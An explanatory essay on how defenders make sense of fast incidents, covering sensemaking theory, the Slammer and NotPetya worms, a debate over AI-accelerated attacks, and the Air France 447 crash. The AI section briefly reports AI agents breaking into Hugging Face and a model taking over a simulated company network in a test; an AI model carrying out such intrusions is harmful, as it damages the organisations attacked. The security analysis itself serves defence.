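# How defenders understand incidents that move faster than people can follow

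## How people make sense of an incident, and three ways it can be too fast

Incident response is the work of noticing, understanding and stopping harmful events in systems that people run, such as an intrusion into a computer network, a failing website, a collapse in share prices, or an aircraft that no longer behaves as its pilots expect. In a security operations centre (SOC), analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks and investigate alerts, which are warnings from software. There are usually far more alerts than analysts, so much of the job is triage, or deciding which alerts matter. Engineers on call take turns being responsible for a service, and a page, a message that calls them to act at once, can wake them at night. Traders watch prices, and pilots supervise the automatic systems that do much of the flying.

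Defenders act better when they know what is happening, but finding out takes time, and software has shortened the time they have. At machine speed, a pace set by software, many steps happen before a person can assess one. Much of the research on how people cope comes from aviation, medicine and nuclear power. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor drew attention to what control room operators could and could not work out.

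### Notice, explain, decide, act

A responder has to notice that something is wrong, explain it, decide what to do, and do it. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives almost the same list, based on a review of thousands of papers and reports on human performance. Its five functions are detecting, sensemaking, decision-making, action and teamwork, and teamwork matters to all the others.

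The steps are less orderly in practice than on paper. In *Behind Human Error*, their review of research on accidents, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) point out that people in a developing incident make a provisional assessment, start on a partial plan, and learn from how the plan goes. Sensemaking is therefore more than diagnosis, because people decide what to do while still working out what is going on from incomplete and changing evidence.

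Two accounts of how people make sense of an incident have been especially influential, and an invented example illustrates both. At two in the afternoon, an analyst at an online shop gets an alert. There have been 4,000 failed logins in ten minutes, where 200 would be normal, and they come from thousands of different internet addresses.

Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The analyst perceives the failed logins and scattered addresses. She takes them to mean that criminals are trying stolen passwords. She projects that a few of the passwords will work and that the thieves will be ordering goods on customers' accounts by evening, so she gets ready to block the addresses.

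Endsley's levels describe what the analyst knows, or thinks she knows, at two o'clock, more than how she got there or how she might change her mind. The data-frame account, which the psychologist Gary Klein introduced in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, covers those processes. A frame is the working explanation into which a person fits new evidence. *Data-Frame Theory*, on Klein's website, describes sensemaking as both fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. One or two early facts usually anchor the frame, and the frame then affects which facts a person looks for. Our analyst has settled on "this is an attack", so she searches for accounts where a login succeeded after a failure and has no reason to look at that day's software releases.

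Then she finds something odd. Each account is failing with the *same* password, over and over, which is a poor way to guess one. And every attempt comes from the shop's own phone app, in a version that went out that morning. She can now do one of three things:

- Question the frame, by checking whether phones with the older version of the app are failing too.
- Keep it, by explaining the oddity away. Attackers can imitate an app, and perhaps their tool has a bug.
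- Replace it with "this is a fault": the update has made customers' phones send an out-of-date password again and again.

Once she replaces the frame, she reads the old evidence differently. The thousands of addresses that looked like a network of hijacked computers belong to customers. Her projection is now that the failures will climb all evening as more phones install the update, so the right action is to withdraw the update. If she had blocked the addresses at two o'clock, she would have locked out the shop's own customers.

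Keeping the frame was still a reasonable option, because attackers do imitate apps. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) later helped to explain why a wrong frame can seem convincing. They analysed 23 cases of people trying to understand complex situations, and modelled each person as building a story from successive changes of state and judging whether each change was plausible. Stolen passwords lead to login attempts, and login attempts lead to failures, so each step in the story was plausible even though the story was false.

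### Fixation and automation surprise

Fixation is keeping a frame after the evidence contradicts it. Woods and colleagues distinguish it from ignorance, because a fixated person's first assessment is usually reasonable given the little evidence available at the time. The person then misses chances to revise it. Woods and colleagues relay three patterns of fixation that Véronique De Keyser and Woods described in 1990.

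In "this and nothing else", people repeat one action or recheck the same data, often knowing that it isn't working. The analyst would block a thousand addresses, see the failures continue, and block a thousand more. In "everything but that", people jump between many explanations but never reach the right one. The analyst would suspect an attack, then a broken database, then the network, but not the app. In "everything is O.K.", people discount the signs that anything has happened, and the analyst would close the alert as another false alarm.

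Fixation is more likely in what Woods and colleagues call garden-path problems, where early clues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer and weaker clues to the right one arrive later. A method that works most of the time then fails, and it is hard to blame the person for using it. Chasing every discrepancy isn't the cure, because many odd readings are false alarms, and someone whose attention jumps to each of them never forms a coherent picture. Woods and colleagues admitted that how practitioners balance sticking with an explanation against pursuing discrepancies was largely unstudied. They did have evidence that fixations usually end when somebody with a fresh view of the situation comes in.

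Automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain, or fails to do something the operator did expect. It is different from fixation, but can trigger it. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) found the risk greatest when three conditions occur together: the system acts without having just been told to, the operator's understanding of how it works has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Pilots in their studies asked questions such as "What is it doing now?"

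Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the cockpit displays of what the automation was doing. By then they had been mistaken for a while and had less time left to recover.

### The time budget

How much does a delay cost? If harm accumulates at a constant rate $r$, the harm done before containment, meaning action that stops an incident from spreading whether or not anyone knows its cause, is the rate times the sum of the four delays:

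$$H = r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{explain}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

Suppose an intruder copies 40 customer records a minute. The defenders take 10 minutes to notice the intrusion, 25 to explain it, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to do it, so the intruder copies 2,000 records in 50 minutes. If they explain the intrusion 20 minutes sooner, the intruder copies 1,200. Saving a minute at any step prevents the same number of records, 40, from being copied.

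When harm spreads by doubling every $d$ seconds, a delay of $t$ seconds multiplies it by $2^{t/d}$. Suppose a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, has infected 10 machines and doubles its reach every 5 minutes. After 50 minutes, it has doubled ten times and infected 10,240 machines. Responding 20 minutes sooner limits it to six doublings and 640 machines, a reduction of fifteen-sixteenths. Harm that grows at a steady rate, such as the loss of records, would fall by only two-fifths. With a doubling time of ten seconds, infections increase a millionfold in a little over three minutes. A real worm would run out of machines to infect first, so the formula holds only for the early part of an outbreak, when a response could still make much difference.

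The four steps overlap, so the total delay is shorter than their sum. But the delays also grow as the incident speeds up. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle: the greater the trouble or the faster the tempo, the more people have to monitor, communicate and keep in mind. Clumsy tools tend to add work at the same time. Putting timings from a calm exercise into the formula would therefore probably underestimate the delays in a fast incident.

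A responder who contains an incident before explaining it removes $t_{\text{explain}}$ from the sum. In the example of the copied records, this cuts the loss from 2,000 to 1,000. However, some of what the responder stops will be harmless, or the containment will itself do the damage, as with the blocked addresses at the online shop.

### Three ways of being too fast

Some events end before anyone perceives them. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) gives the clearest examples, 18,520 extreme movements in share prices between 2006 and 2011. The crashes lasted less than 650 milliseconds and the upward spikes less than 950. The paper attributes them to a shift in markets from a mixture of people and machines to a phase in which, on these timescales, only machines take part. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) covers price movements lasting a few seconds in 2007–2008,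 2014 and 2021. It is more cautious about causes and mentions the behaviour of human traders as another possible mechanism, but it also describes human intervention as severely limited on such timescales. In the time budget, $t_{\text{notice}}$ alone is longer than the event, so skill and training can't help during it, and any protection has to be in place beforehand.

In other incidents, people can watch what is happening but don't have time to work out why. Woods and colleagues reconstruct a case from an operating theatre in which a heart patient's blood pressure suddenly fell. An infusion device was letting sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, flow freely into the patient. The physicians had switched the device off as soon as the pressure dropped and an alarm sounded for the second time. They assumed that no drug could flow while it was off, so they ruled it out as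 the cause. Its displays were consistent with this, and a metal shield hid the bag as it emptied.

They didn't diagnose the cause in time, but they stopped trying to explain the fall in blood pressure and treated it. The drugs they chose to raise the pressure happened to be ideal against an overdose of nitroprusside, and the patient came to no harm. They found the cause only when somebody went to hang a bag of the new drug on the stand and noticed the old bag, by then nearly empty. Acting first saved the patient and led them to the missing evidence. It worked because low blood pressure is dangerous whatever causes it and has a treatment that does not depend on the cause. A responder can't rely on this approach when an attack and a fault need different treatments and the wrong one makes things worse.

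People can also fail to keep up with an incident when each step is slow enough to follow, because the full record is too large to read. If a system writes 20,000 log entries and a person needs 20 seconds to understand each one, reading them all takes about 111 hours, or nearly fourteen eight-hour shifts. Ten readers could split the entries and finish in about eleven hours, but each would see only a tenth of the record, and the entries that matter may make sense only when read together. An AI agent, a model that pursues a task through a series of actions with software tools, can leave a record like this after working unattended for a weekend, with no single entry that looks alarming.

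Woods and colleagues write that in critical incidents, the data that turned out to matter was usually there, but it was difficult to pick out from everything else. Among the myths about how people think, they list the belief that if data is physically available, people should appreciate its significance. Saying in such a case that the defenders had the information reflects this belief.

### What a postmortem can and cannot show

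Most of what outsiders know about incidents comes from postmortems, written reconstructions made after the event. A good postmortem gives reliable times, because logs and messages record when an alert fired, when somebody opened it, what they typed and when the harm stopped. Readers can often work out the four delays from these records. The responders' beliefs are harder to recover unless they wrote them down as they went or an investigator interviewed them soon afterwards. Investigators who trace causes backwards from the outcome tend to stop at the first person whose action now looks wrong.

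Readers of an incident account also know how it ended, which distorts their judgment. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff began publishing in 1975, people read about an event and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Some were told which outcome had occurred and asked to ignore it. They still rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told, whichever outcome it was, an effect known as hindsight bias. People also overestimate what others could have foreseen and misremember their own earlier predictions. A related effect, outcome bias, is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthetists tended to rate the same care as substandard if the patient had fared badly and as acceptable if not.

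Woods and colleagues, who review these experiments, describe a real case of the bias. In September 1991 a failure at an AT&T building in New York caused a major outage, and an executive of its rival MCI said on television that it came down to "common sense and attention to detail", because staff had ignored alarms. Woods and colleagues read the official inquiry as showing that the focus on alarms was partly misleading, and that the failures lay in how AT&T organised and managed the facility.

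Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to cure it, but asking them to explain how other outcomes could have happened works better. In a postmortem, that means taking each moment when someone held the wrong frame and asking what other explanations would have fit the evidence at the time.

Such an exercise can't supply incidents that nobody wrote up. Woods and colleagues note that only catastrophic failures get public scrutiny, while the many times people caught a problem early enough go unrecorded. Suppose a team treats every sudden surge of traffic as an attack and is right 95 times in 100. Those 95 cases end in ten minutes and leave a line in a log. The other five become outages, each with a postmortem, and someone who reads only those five would conclude that the team always mistakes faults for attacks.

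## Slammer and NotPetya: computer worms that spread before anyone understood them

A worm breaks into a computer, copies itself there, and uses that computer to look for others to infect. Nobody has to open an attachment or click a link, so how fast a worm spreads depends mainly on how quickly an infected machine can find another vulnerable one. When Slammer spread in January 2003, this took a few seconds.

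### How Slammer spread

Slammer began spreading slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program, through a flaw that David Litchfield had found six months earlier. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many owners hadn't installed it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from recordings of the worm's traffic to several large blocks of internet addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. It infected at least 74,856 addresses in the first half hour.

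Slammer fitted into a single network packet of 404 bytes. Each infected machine sent copies to random addresses without waiting for replies, at an average of about 4,000 a second. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, and the number of machines it infected took about 37 minutes to double.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same doubling time as the measurements. There are about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses of the kind Slammer guessed at. If 75,000 of them were vulnerable, one guess in 57,000 found a victim, so each infected machine produced a new infection about every 14 seconds. The new victims started guessing at once, which brings the doubling time down to about 10 seconds. Going from one machine to 75,000 at the measured rate takes

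$$\log_2 75{,}000 \approx 16.2 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 16.2 \times 8.5\text{ s} \approx 138\text{ s}.$$

At Code Red's pace, the same 16.2 doublings would take ten hours.

The real outbreak took longer than 138 seconds, partly because a worm that guesses addresses at random slows down as more of its guesses land on machines it has already infected. Slammer also ran short of bandwidth. After about three minutes, its traffic levelled off at 55 million packets a second, roughly what 14,000 machines would send at the early average rate. Moore and colleagues explained in a later article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), that each new infection had to compete with existing ones for bandwidth, and that some networks failed under the load.

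The congestion also caused the damage. Slammer cut off sites by filling their network links with traffic, though it carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals.

### What the network operators saw

Engineers who run large networks discussed the traffic that night on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). Three of the discussions they started on 25 January 2003 were titled *Level3 routing issues?*, *New worm / port 1434?* and *DOS?*. The titles refer to three possible explanations for the same traffic: a fault at a large internet carrier, a worm, and a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods a target with traffic to knock it offline.

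The first explanation was a network fault. A member who signed as hc had seen routes to many of Level3's networks vanish and asked whether anyone else had. At 06:04 UTC, Alex Rubenstein doubted that explanation because nearly half the ports on his network were in alarm, with strange traffic going to customers whom nobody ever attacked. He thought the problem had been building for "the last couple hours". Slammer had in fact been spreading for 34 minutes, and it had infected most of its victims in the first few.

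At 06:19 Aaron Burnett provided a useful clue, reporting that traffic from all over the world had been flooding UDP port 1434 since about 05:30. UDP sends data without first opening a connection, and a port number tells the receiving computer which program should get the data. Soon afterwards another NANOG member, who had a sample of the traffic, wrote that nothing was clear "except that it's all aimed at 1434". At 06:32, about an hour after the flood began, Avleen Vig correctly suggested that a new worm was attacking SQL Server on that port.

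At 06:59 Josh Richards described a customer who normally sent a quarter of a megabit a second and had suddenly sent 70. A suspicious ICMP packet, a type of control message, had arrived just before the burst. Richards supposed that the packet had triggered it and that somebody was preparing a large denial-of-service attack. A minute later Christopher Wolff asked the list for the addresses the traffic was coming from, so that he could block them. Blocking addresses is sensible when a few machines are attacking, but it was hopeless against 75,000 or more. Wolff had also been disconnecting customers as "DOS targets", and then noticed that they were all running Windows and wondered about a new flaw. If those customers were infected, he was right to disconnect them, but they were sources of the flood rather than its targets.

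Doubts and mistakes continued for hours. At 07:19 Mike Tancsa asked whether SQL Server was really involved, since it normally used port 1433. His objection was fair, because the flaw was in a companion service that listens on port 1434. At 08:05 Gary Coates announced that this was an old worm and linked to a security advisory from 1996.

Meanwhile, operators already had a remedy. At 07:03 Pete Ashdown advised blocking UDP port 1434 in both directions. Eight minutes later Michael Bacarella gave similar advice on Bugtraq, a mailing list about software flaws, under the title *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!* Bacarella wrongly thought the worm was flooding addresses with pings, and offered "no guarantees that this information is correct", but the advice worked. Troy Rader had blocked the traffic by 07:52 and wanted to know how significant it was. At 08:28 Phil Rosenthal posted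 a more exact filter, which dropped only 404-byte UDP packets to port 1434 and counted them under the label "codered-4", after the earlier Code Red worm.

Nobody on either list published a full account of the worm's code until 12:07, five hours after Ashdown's advice, when a Bugtraq member called cstone posted an annotated version. It showed that the worm did nothing except send itself to random addresses. The security company eEye followed at 15:11 with *SQL Sapphire Worm Analysis*, and later corrected its statement of which versions were affected. Before these analyses appeared, people who had stopped the flood still didn't know how the worm worked. At 10:11 Scott Call, who already had filters in place, was asking how to block the ICMP "trigger". Moore and colleagues' account of the worm describes no trigger, since one UDP packet was enough to infect a machine.

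To filter out Slammer, operators needed only a feature that all of its traffic shared and almost no legitimate traffic had. The port number was such a feature, and they could see it long before they could explain the traffic. They were lucky that the worm used port 1434. Matthew Kaufman pointed out the next day that few networks needed to exchange traffic on that port, whereas blocking Code Red's port would have blocked the web. Moore and colleagues agree that filtering a busier port could have done more harm than the worm.

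Moore and colleagues found that many sites were filtering within an hour, so some operators must have acted on their own readings before anyone gave advice on the list. But even the earliest filters went in long after Slammer had reached almost every machine it could, so they relieved the congestion without limiting the spread. A worm that went quiet after infecting its victims would have produced no flood to filter, and Moore and colleagues thought it might have taken hours or days just to identify.

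Other countermeasures added to the trouble. Rob Thomas warned colleagues against having their routers log each blocked packet, because the logging alone could overwhelm a router. Three days later Cowie, of the measurement firm Renesys, confirmed that engineers had caused some of the night's routing failures by discarding traffic that the receiving networks' routers needed to maintain connections with neighbouring routers.

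The list was slow as well. Ashdown's message reached an archive at MIT 67 minutes after it was sent, and Rosenthal's took 106 minutes. A blunt reply to Wolff, "Forget IPs", took more than four hours. The worm may not have caused the delays, since the title of one thread that day, "nanog list delayed again", suggests they had happened before. Some of the people who kept asking what was going on may have done so because the answer had not reached them.

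### NotPetya: a wiper that asked for money

Slammer's victims could clear it from a machine by restarting the database and blocking the port, but NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, left its victims with disks they couldn't read. The attackers had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for filing taxes. It then spread through company networks by exploiting a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched in March, and by collecting passwords from the memory of infected machines and using them to log in to others. The second method worked even on fully patched computers. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that NotPetya took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds and part of a transit hub's in 16 seconds.

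After a delay, an infected machine restarted and displayed a fake disk-repair screen, then a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Nearly everyone took the program for ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and sells back the key. That frame was reasonable because the program borrowed code from Petya, a real ransomware family from 2016, and because WannaCry, a ransomware worm that used the same Windows flaw, had spread worldwide six weeks before. In the data-frame account, the demand for money was a very strong anchor for this frame.

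NotPetya's payment system was its oddest feature. Professional extortionists make it easy to pay, but NotPetya directed every victim to the same bitcoin address and a single email account, which its German provider, Posteo, closed the same day. Nicholas Weaver, who had worked on the Slammer measurements, told the journalist Brian Krebs that day that NotPetya was probably a destructive attack, or a test of one, made to look like ransomware.

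On 28 June, about a day after the outbreak began, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the attackers could not use the identification code on NotPetya's screen to restore a victim's disk. Real Petya displayed a code from which its creators could work out the victim's key, but NotPetya filled the same space with random characters. Matt Suiche, of the security firm Comae, separately concluded the same day that NotPetya was a wiper, a program meant to destroy data. In February 2018 the British and US governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

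During that day, a few dozen victims paid about $10,000 in total and got nothing in return. The money was trivial compared with the damage. Waiting for a key would have been a worse mistake, because the only way to recover was to rebuild from backups. Comparisons with WannaCry also encouraged people to think that patched machines were safe. It is hard to say how many organisations lost time in these ways, because victims had little reason to publish what they had believed.

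The best-known response to NotPetya was at the shipping company Maersk, where staff at the Copenhagen headquarters watched screens go black one after another. According to Greenberg, they ran through the building telling people to switch off their computers or pull out the network cables, and IT staff took more than two hours to disconnect the company's whole global network. Disconnecting was correct whether the program was built to extort money or to destroy data, so staff did not need to know which. But at the speeds Greenberg reports, two hours was far too long to save most of the machines. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

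NotPetya nearly destroyed Maersk's records of who could log in to what. Maersk kept them on about 150 servers that copied one another, so each served as a backup for the rest. The worm wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the worm arrived and before anyone knew of the threat.

### Has AI made attackers faster?

Companies that sell security products now warn that AI lets attackers move at machine speed. Their usual evidence is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to a second machine or to greater privileges. CrowdStrike, a security company, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. Its annual reports give this series:

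| Year | Average breakout time | Change in minutes | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14 | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −22 | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −14 | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −19 | −40% |

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017 by activating a kill switch in its code, attacked the vendors' claim in *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on the blog MalwareTech in September 2026. The main argument is that automated attacks have been fast for decades. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988, Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and an empty server connected to the internet today will receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. By this account, vendors use "machine speed" to refer to the part of an intrusion that people still do by hand, which is moving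 through a network after getting in. Hutchins thinks an ordinary script could do most of that too, and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough.

NotPetya spread through networks by itself, without AI. It took over part of a transit hub in 16 seconds, while the fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds to reach a second machine.

Hutchins also argues that breakout times were already falling steadily before generative AI. The table only partly supports this. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so 2021 to 2022 is the only interval that falls almost entirely before it. The fall looks steady in minutes, but the 2025 drop was the largest in percentage terms. A growing effect of AI could explain that, but so could better scripts or a change in which intrusions CrowdStrike saw. Breakout time measures only how quickly an intruder moved,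 so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Hutchins notes that CrowdStrike reports an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled" attackers but doesn't establish that AI caused the acceleration.

Hutchins bases the claim that criminals rarely use AI to run intrusions largely on more than a decade of studying their servers and source code. Few people have that experience, so it is valuable but hard for others to check. Hutchins also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. The institute published no timings, and Hutchins found no reliable comparison of AI and human breakout times. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

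AI-enabled attacks may be becoming more common. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where alerts fired but paged no one. In November, *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reported on a responder who had spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the incident response firms were at capacity. One responder's experience can't show how common such attacks are, but Hutchins's claim that they are extremely rare needs rechecking every few months.

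The argument about defence holds up better, because it doesn't depend on who or what is attacking. Vendors offer AI that triages alerts faster. In the time budget, this shortens the time to explain an incident and leaves the time to decide and act alone. Hutchins observes that in many organisations the SOC can declare an emergency but can't disconnect anything without consulting other departments. If that takes 30 minutes and the average intruder breaks out in 29, instant triage would still be too late. (A further claim, that AI models are themselves slow at triage, is weaker. Hutchins estimates that one would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to triage a text as long as the article, but the estimate uses the speed at which models write, and they read much faster.)

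Hutchins would rather remove the opportunities beforehand by storing passwords where an intruder can't reach them, giving each machine a different administrator password, and blocking unnecessary connections between office computers. For the few alerts that are almost never false, such as those for software copying passwords out of memory, the system should cut off the machine at once and let people investigate afterwards. Some vendors give similar advice. In Townsend (2026), *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*, Steve Wallin of IBM argues that the speed of AI-assisted attacks makes preventive security more urgent.

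Both worms support the case for prevention. A six-month-old patch would have stopped Slammer, and protected passwords and divided networks would have slowed NotPetya even where patching didn't. But organisations often leave such work undone. Greenberg reported that some of Maersk's IT staff had warned about its outdated software and undivided network before the attack, and that managers had approved and funded an overhaul. The overhaul never went ahead because it was not among the targets that determined senior IT managers' bonuses.

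## Air France 447 and the study of automation surprise

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected 4 minutes and 23 seconds before impact. Network operators filtered Slammer before anyone had explained it. The pilots also had a remedy that did not depend on a full diagnosis, but they never used it.

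The engines and flight controls of the Airbus A330 worked until it hit the sea. Only the speed readings failed at first, and they recovered in about a minute. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigator BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed. Searchers raised the recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash. The recordings show what the pilots said and did, but BEA had to infer most of what they believed, and it usually says so.

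### The first 46 seconds

The captain had gone to rest at about 02:00 UTC, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The junior co-pilot, aged 32, was flying. He had 2,936 hours of experience, 807 of them on the A330. He was worried about turbulence ahead and had wanted to climb above the clouds. The senior co-pilot, aged 37, was monitoring and had 6,547 hours of experience.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the senior co-pilot's display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers also switched from "normal law", which stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft however hard he pulls back on the stick, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. In a stall, the air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose lift, so the pilot has to lower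 the nose to recover.

The junior co-pilot said, "I have the controls". A gust had rolled the aircraft to the right, and he corrected with large movements from side to side. He also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. BEA finds the first pull fairly easy to understand, because he was startled and the blocked probes had made his altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet. It can't establish why he kept pulling. In its simulation of the flight without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its height and pitch changed little.

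Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the senior co-pilot correctly said "we've lost the speeds". He then read out messages from the ECAM, the cockpit display that lists faults and suggests actions. The messages listed disconnected automatic systems and lost protections but did not include the cause, even though the computers had changed control law because a check designed to detect blocked probes had tripped. The ECAM also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

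The senior co-pilot noticed the climb. "According to all three you're climbing", he said, and he told his colleague several times to descend. The junior co-pilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. On this aircraft, one pilot can't easily see how the other is moving his control stick, so the senior co-pilot may not have known that his colleague had been pulling back. The senior co-pilot returned to diagnosing the problem and switched his colleague's display to another source of speed data. The original source was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading. Then he started calling the captain.

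### What did the pilots think was happening?

The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound, began sounding continuously at 02:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The junior co-pilot applied full thrust and pulled back again. About 15 seconds later, all three speed displays were working and showed 185 knots. The original fault was over, but the aircraft was now stalling. It reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

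BEA thinks the junior co-pilot may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. He had reduced thrust shortly before the warning. Fifty-one seconds after it started, he said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the engines to idle and then tried to extend the speedbrakes. The noise of the air, the shaking of the aircraft and an arrow on his display all supported this belief. The arrow indicated acceleration around the time the warning began because the speed measured by the probe on his side had just jumped back to its true value, although his display no longer showed that speed. Pilots learned in training that shaking could mean either a stall or excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

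But the pilot applied full thrust when the stall warning began, and a pilot who thinks he is going too fast doesn't do that. Full thrust with the nose about 12.5 degrees up was the trained response to a stall warning just after take-off, and he may have remembered the response but not that it applied only there. BEA concludes that he mixed responses to two opposite problems. He may also have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which was true in normal law. His colleague had called out the change to alternate law, but nothing the pilot said shows that he understood what it implied.

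The senior co-pilot seems not to have settled on an explanation. He turned on the wing anti-icing, changed data sources and waited for help. In the transcript quoted in Reuters' *How pilots wrestled in vain to save Air France jet* (2011), he mutters "So is he coming?" The crew's behavior resembles the "everything but that" pattern of fixation, since they tried many things but never considered a stall.

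The captain returned at about 02:11:42 and didn't identify the stall either. A newcomer often notices what a fixated crew has missed, but the captain had little to go on. The altitude was about 35,000 feet, close to where it had been when he left, and within seconds all the speed readings disappeared and the stall warning stopped. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything", but they had no time to explain the order of events.

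At 02:12:02 the junior co-pilot said "I have no more displays". He lowered the nose about fifteen seconds later, but not for long enough. Near the end, both pilots were moving their sticks at once. When the recording ended, the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. It was therefore descending at roughly 45 degrees, with its nose still 16 degrees above the horizon.

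### Why lowering the nose set off the alarm

The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. Sensors on the fuselage measure this angle, but they are reliable only in a strong enough airflow. To prevent false alarms, the designers made the computers reject the angle readings when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, which also stopped the stall warning from sounding.

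By the time the captain returned, the angle of attack was over 40 degrees. The Pitot probes point forward, so with air coming from far below, they measured much less than the aircraft's real speed. When the measured speeds fell under 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped, though the stall had deepened. When the junior co-pilot lowered the nose, the airflow came from closer to the front and the measured speeds rose. The computers then accepted the angle readings again, and the warning returned.

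| Position | Measured speed | Angle reading | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep stall, nose held up | Below 60 knots | Rejected | Silent |
| Still stalled, nose lowered somewhat | Above 60 knots | Accepted, 35 degrees or more | Sounds |
| Recovered | Well above 60 knots | Accepted, below the threshold | Silent |

The aircraft never reached the third state, which would have required the crew to keep the nose down while the alarm sounded. The warning restarted ten times after 02:11:45, and at least twice the junior co-pilot appears to have responded by pulling up, which silenced it. Anyone learning from the alarm by trial and error would have learned to pull up, which was the wrong response.

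This came late in the accident, so it probably isn't the main explanation of the crash. BEA thought the aircraft was probably beyond recovery by the time the captain got back, and the stall warning had sounded continuously for the 54 seconds before that. An earlier flaw may have mattered more. In the first ten seconds, the same warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time. The aircraft was close to a stall, but the angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on measured speed. The blocked probes made the aircraft appear so slow that this threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, which cut the warning off. "What is that?" the senior co-pilot asked. After hearing two brief warnings for no visible reason, both men may have distrusted the long one.

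### Other crews did much the same and landed

The known remedy for unreliable speed readings was simple. If the fault endangered the flight, the crew should turn off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight directors, the bars on the display that show where to point the nose. At cruising height they should then set climb thrust and hold the nose at 5 degrees. A pilot can do this from memory without knowing why the speeds are wrong, and it keeps the aircraft safe while the crew look for the cause.

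However, the condition about danger meant that the crew still had to do part of the diagnosis. They had to recognise that the problem was with the speed readings, and then judge that it threatened the flight. Air France crews had practised the manoeuvre just after take-off, where the threat is hitting the ground, and BEA thinks this may have led them to associate it with low altitude.

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330 or A340 aircraft lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. The BEA found no sign that any of the crews had used the procedure for unreliable speed readings. Most crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising or irrelevant. Yet apart from some deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, and all the crews later got the autopilot back.

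Ignoring the procedure therefore can't by itself explain the loss of flight 447. The sustained pull on the stick stands out. Even a rough first reaction did not have to be fatal. On a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled the nose up after their probes iced over, one of them as far as his stick would go. They pushed the nose firmly down each time the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

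Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that probes were icing up. They counted on the procedure to control the risk until the probes were replaced, but nobody had asked whether crews were using it, because the earlier flights had ended safely. Air France had fitted the first replacement probes to one of its aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off.

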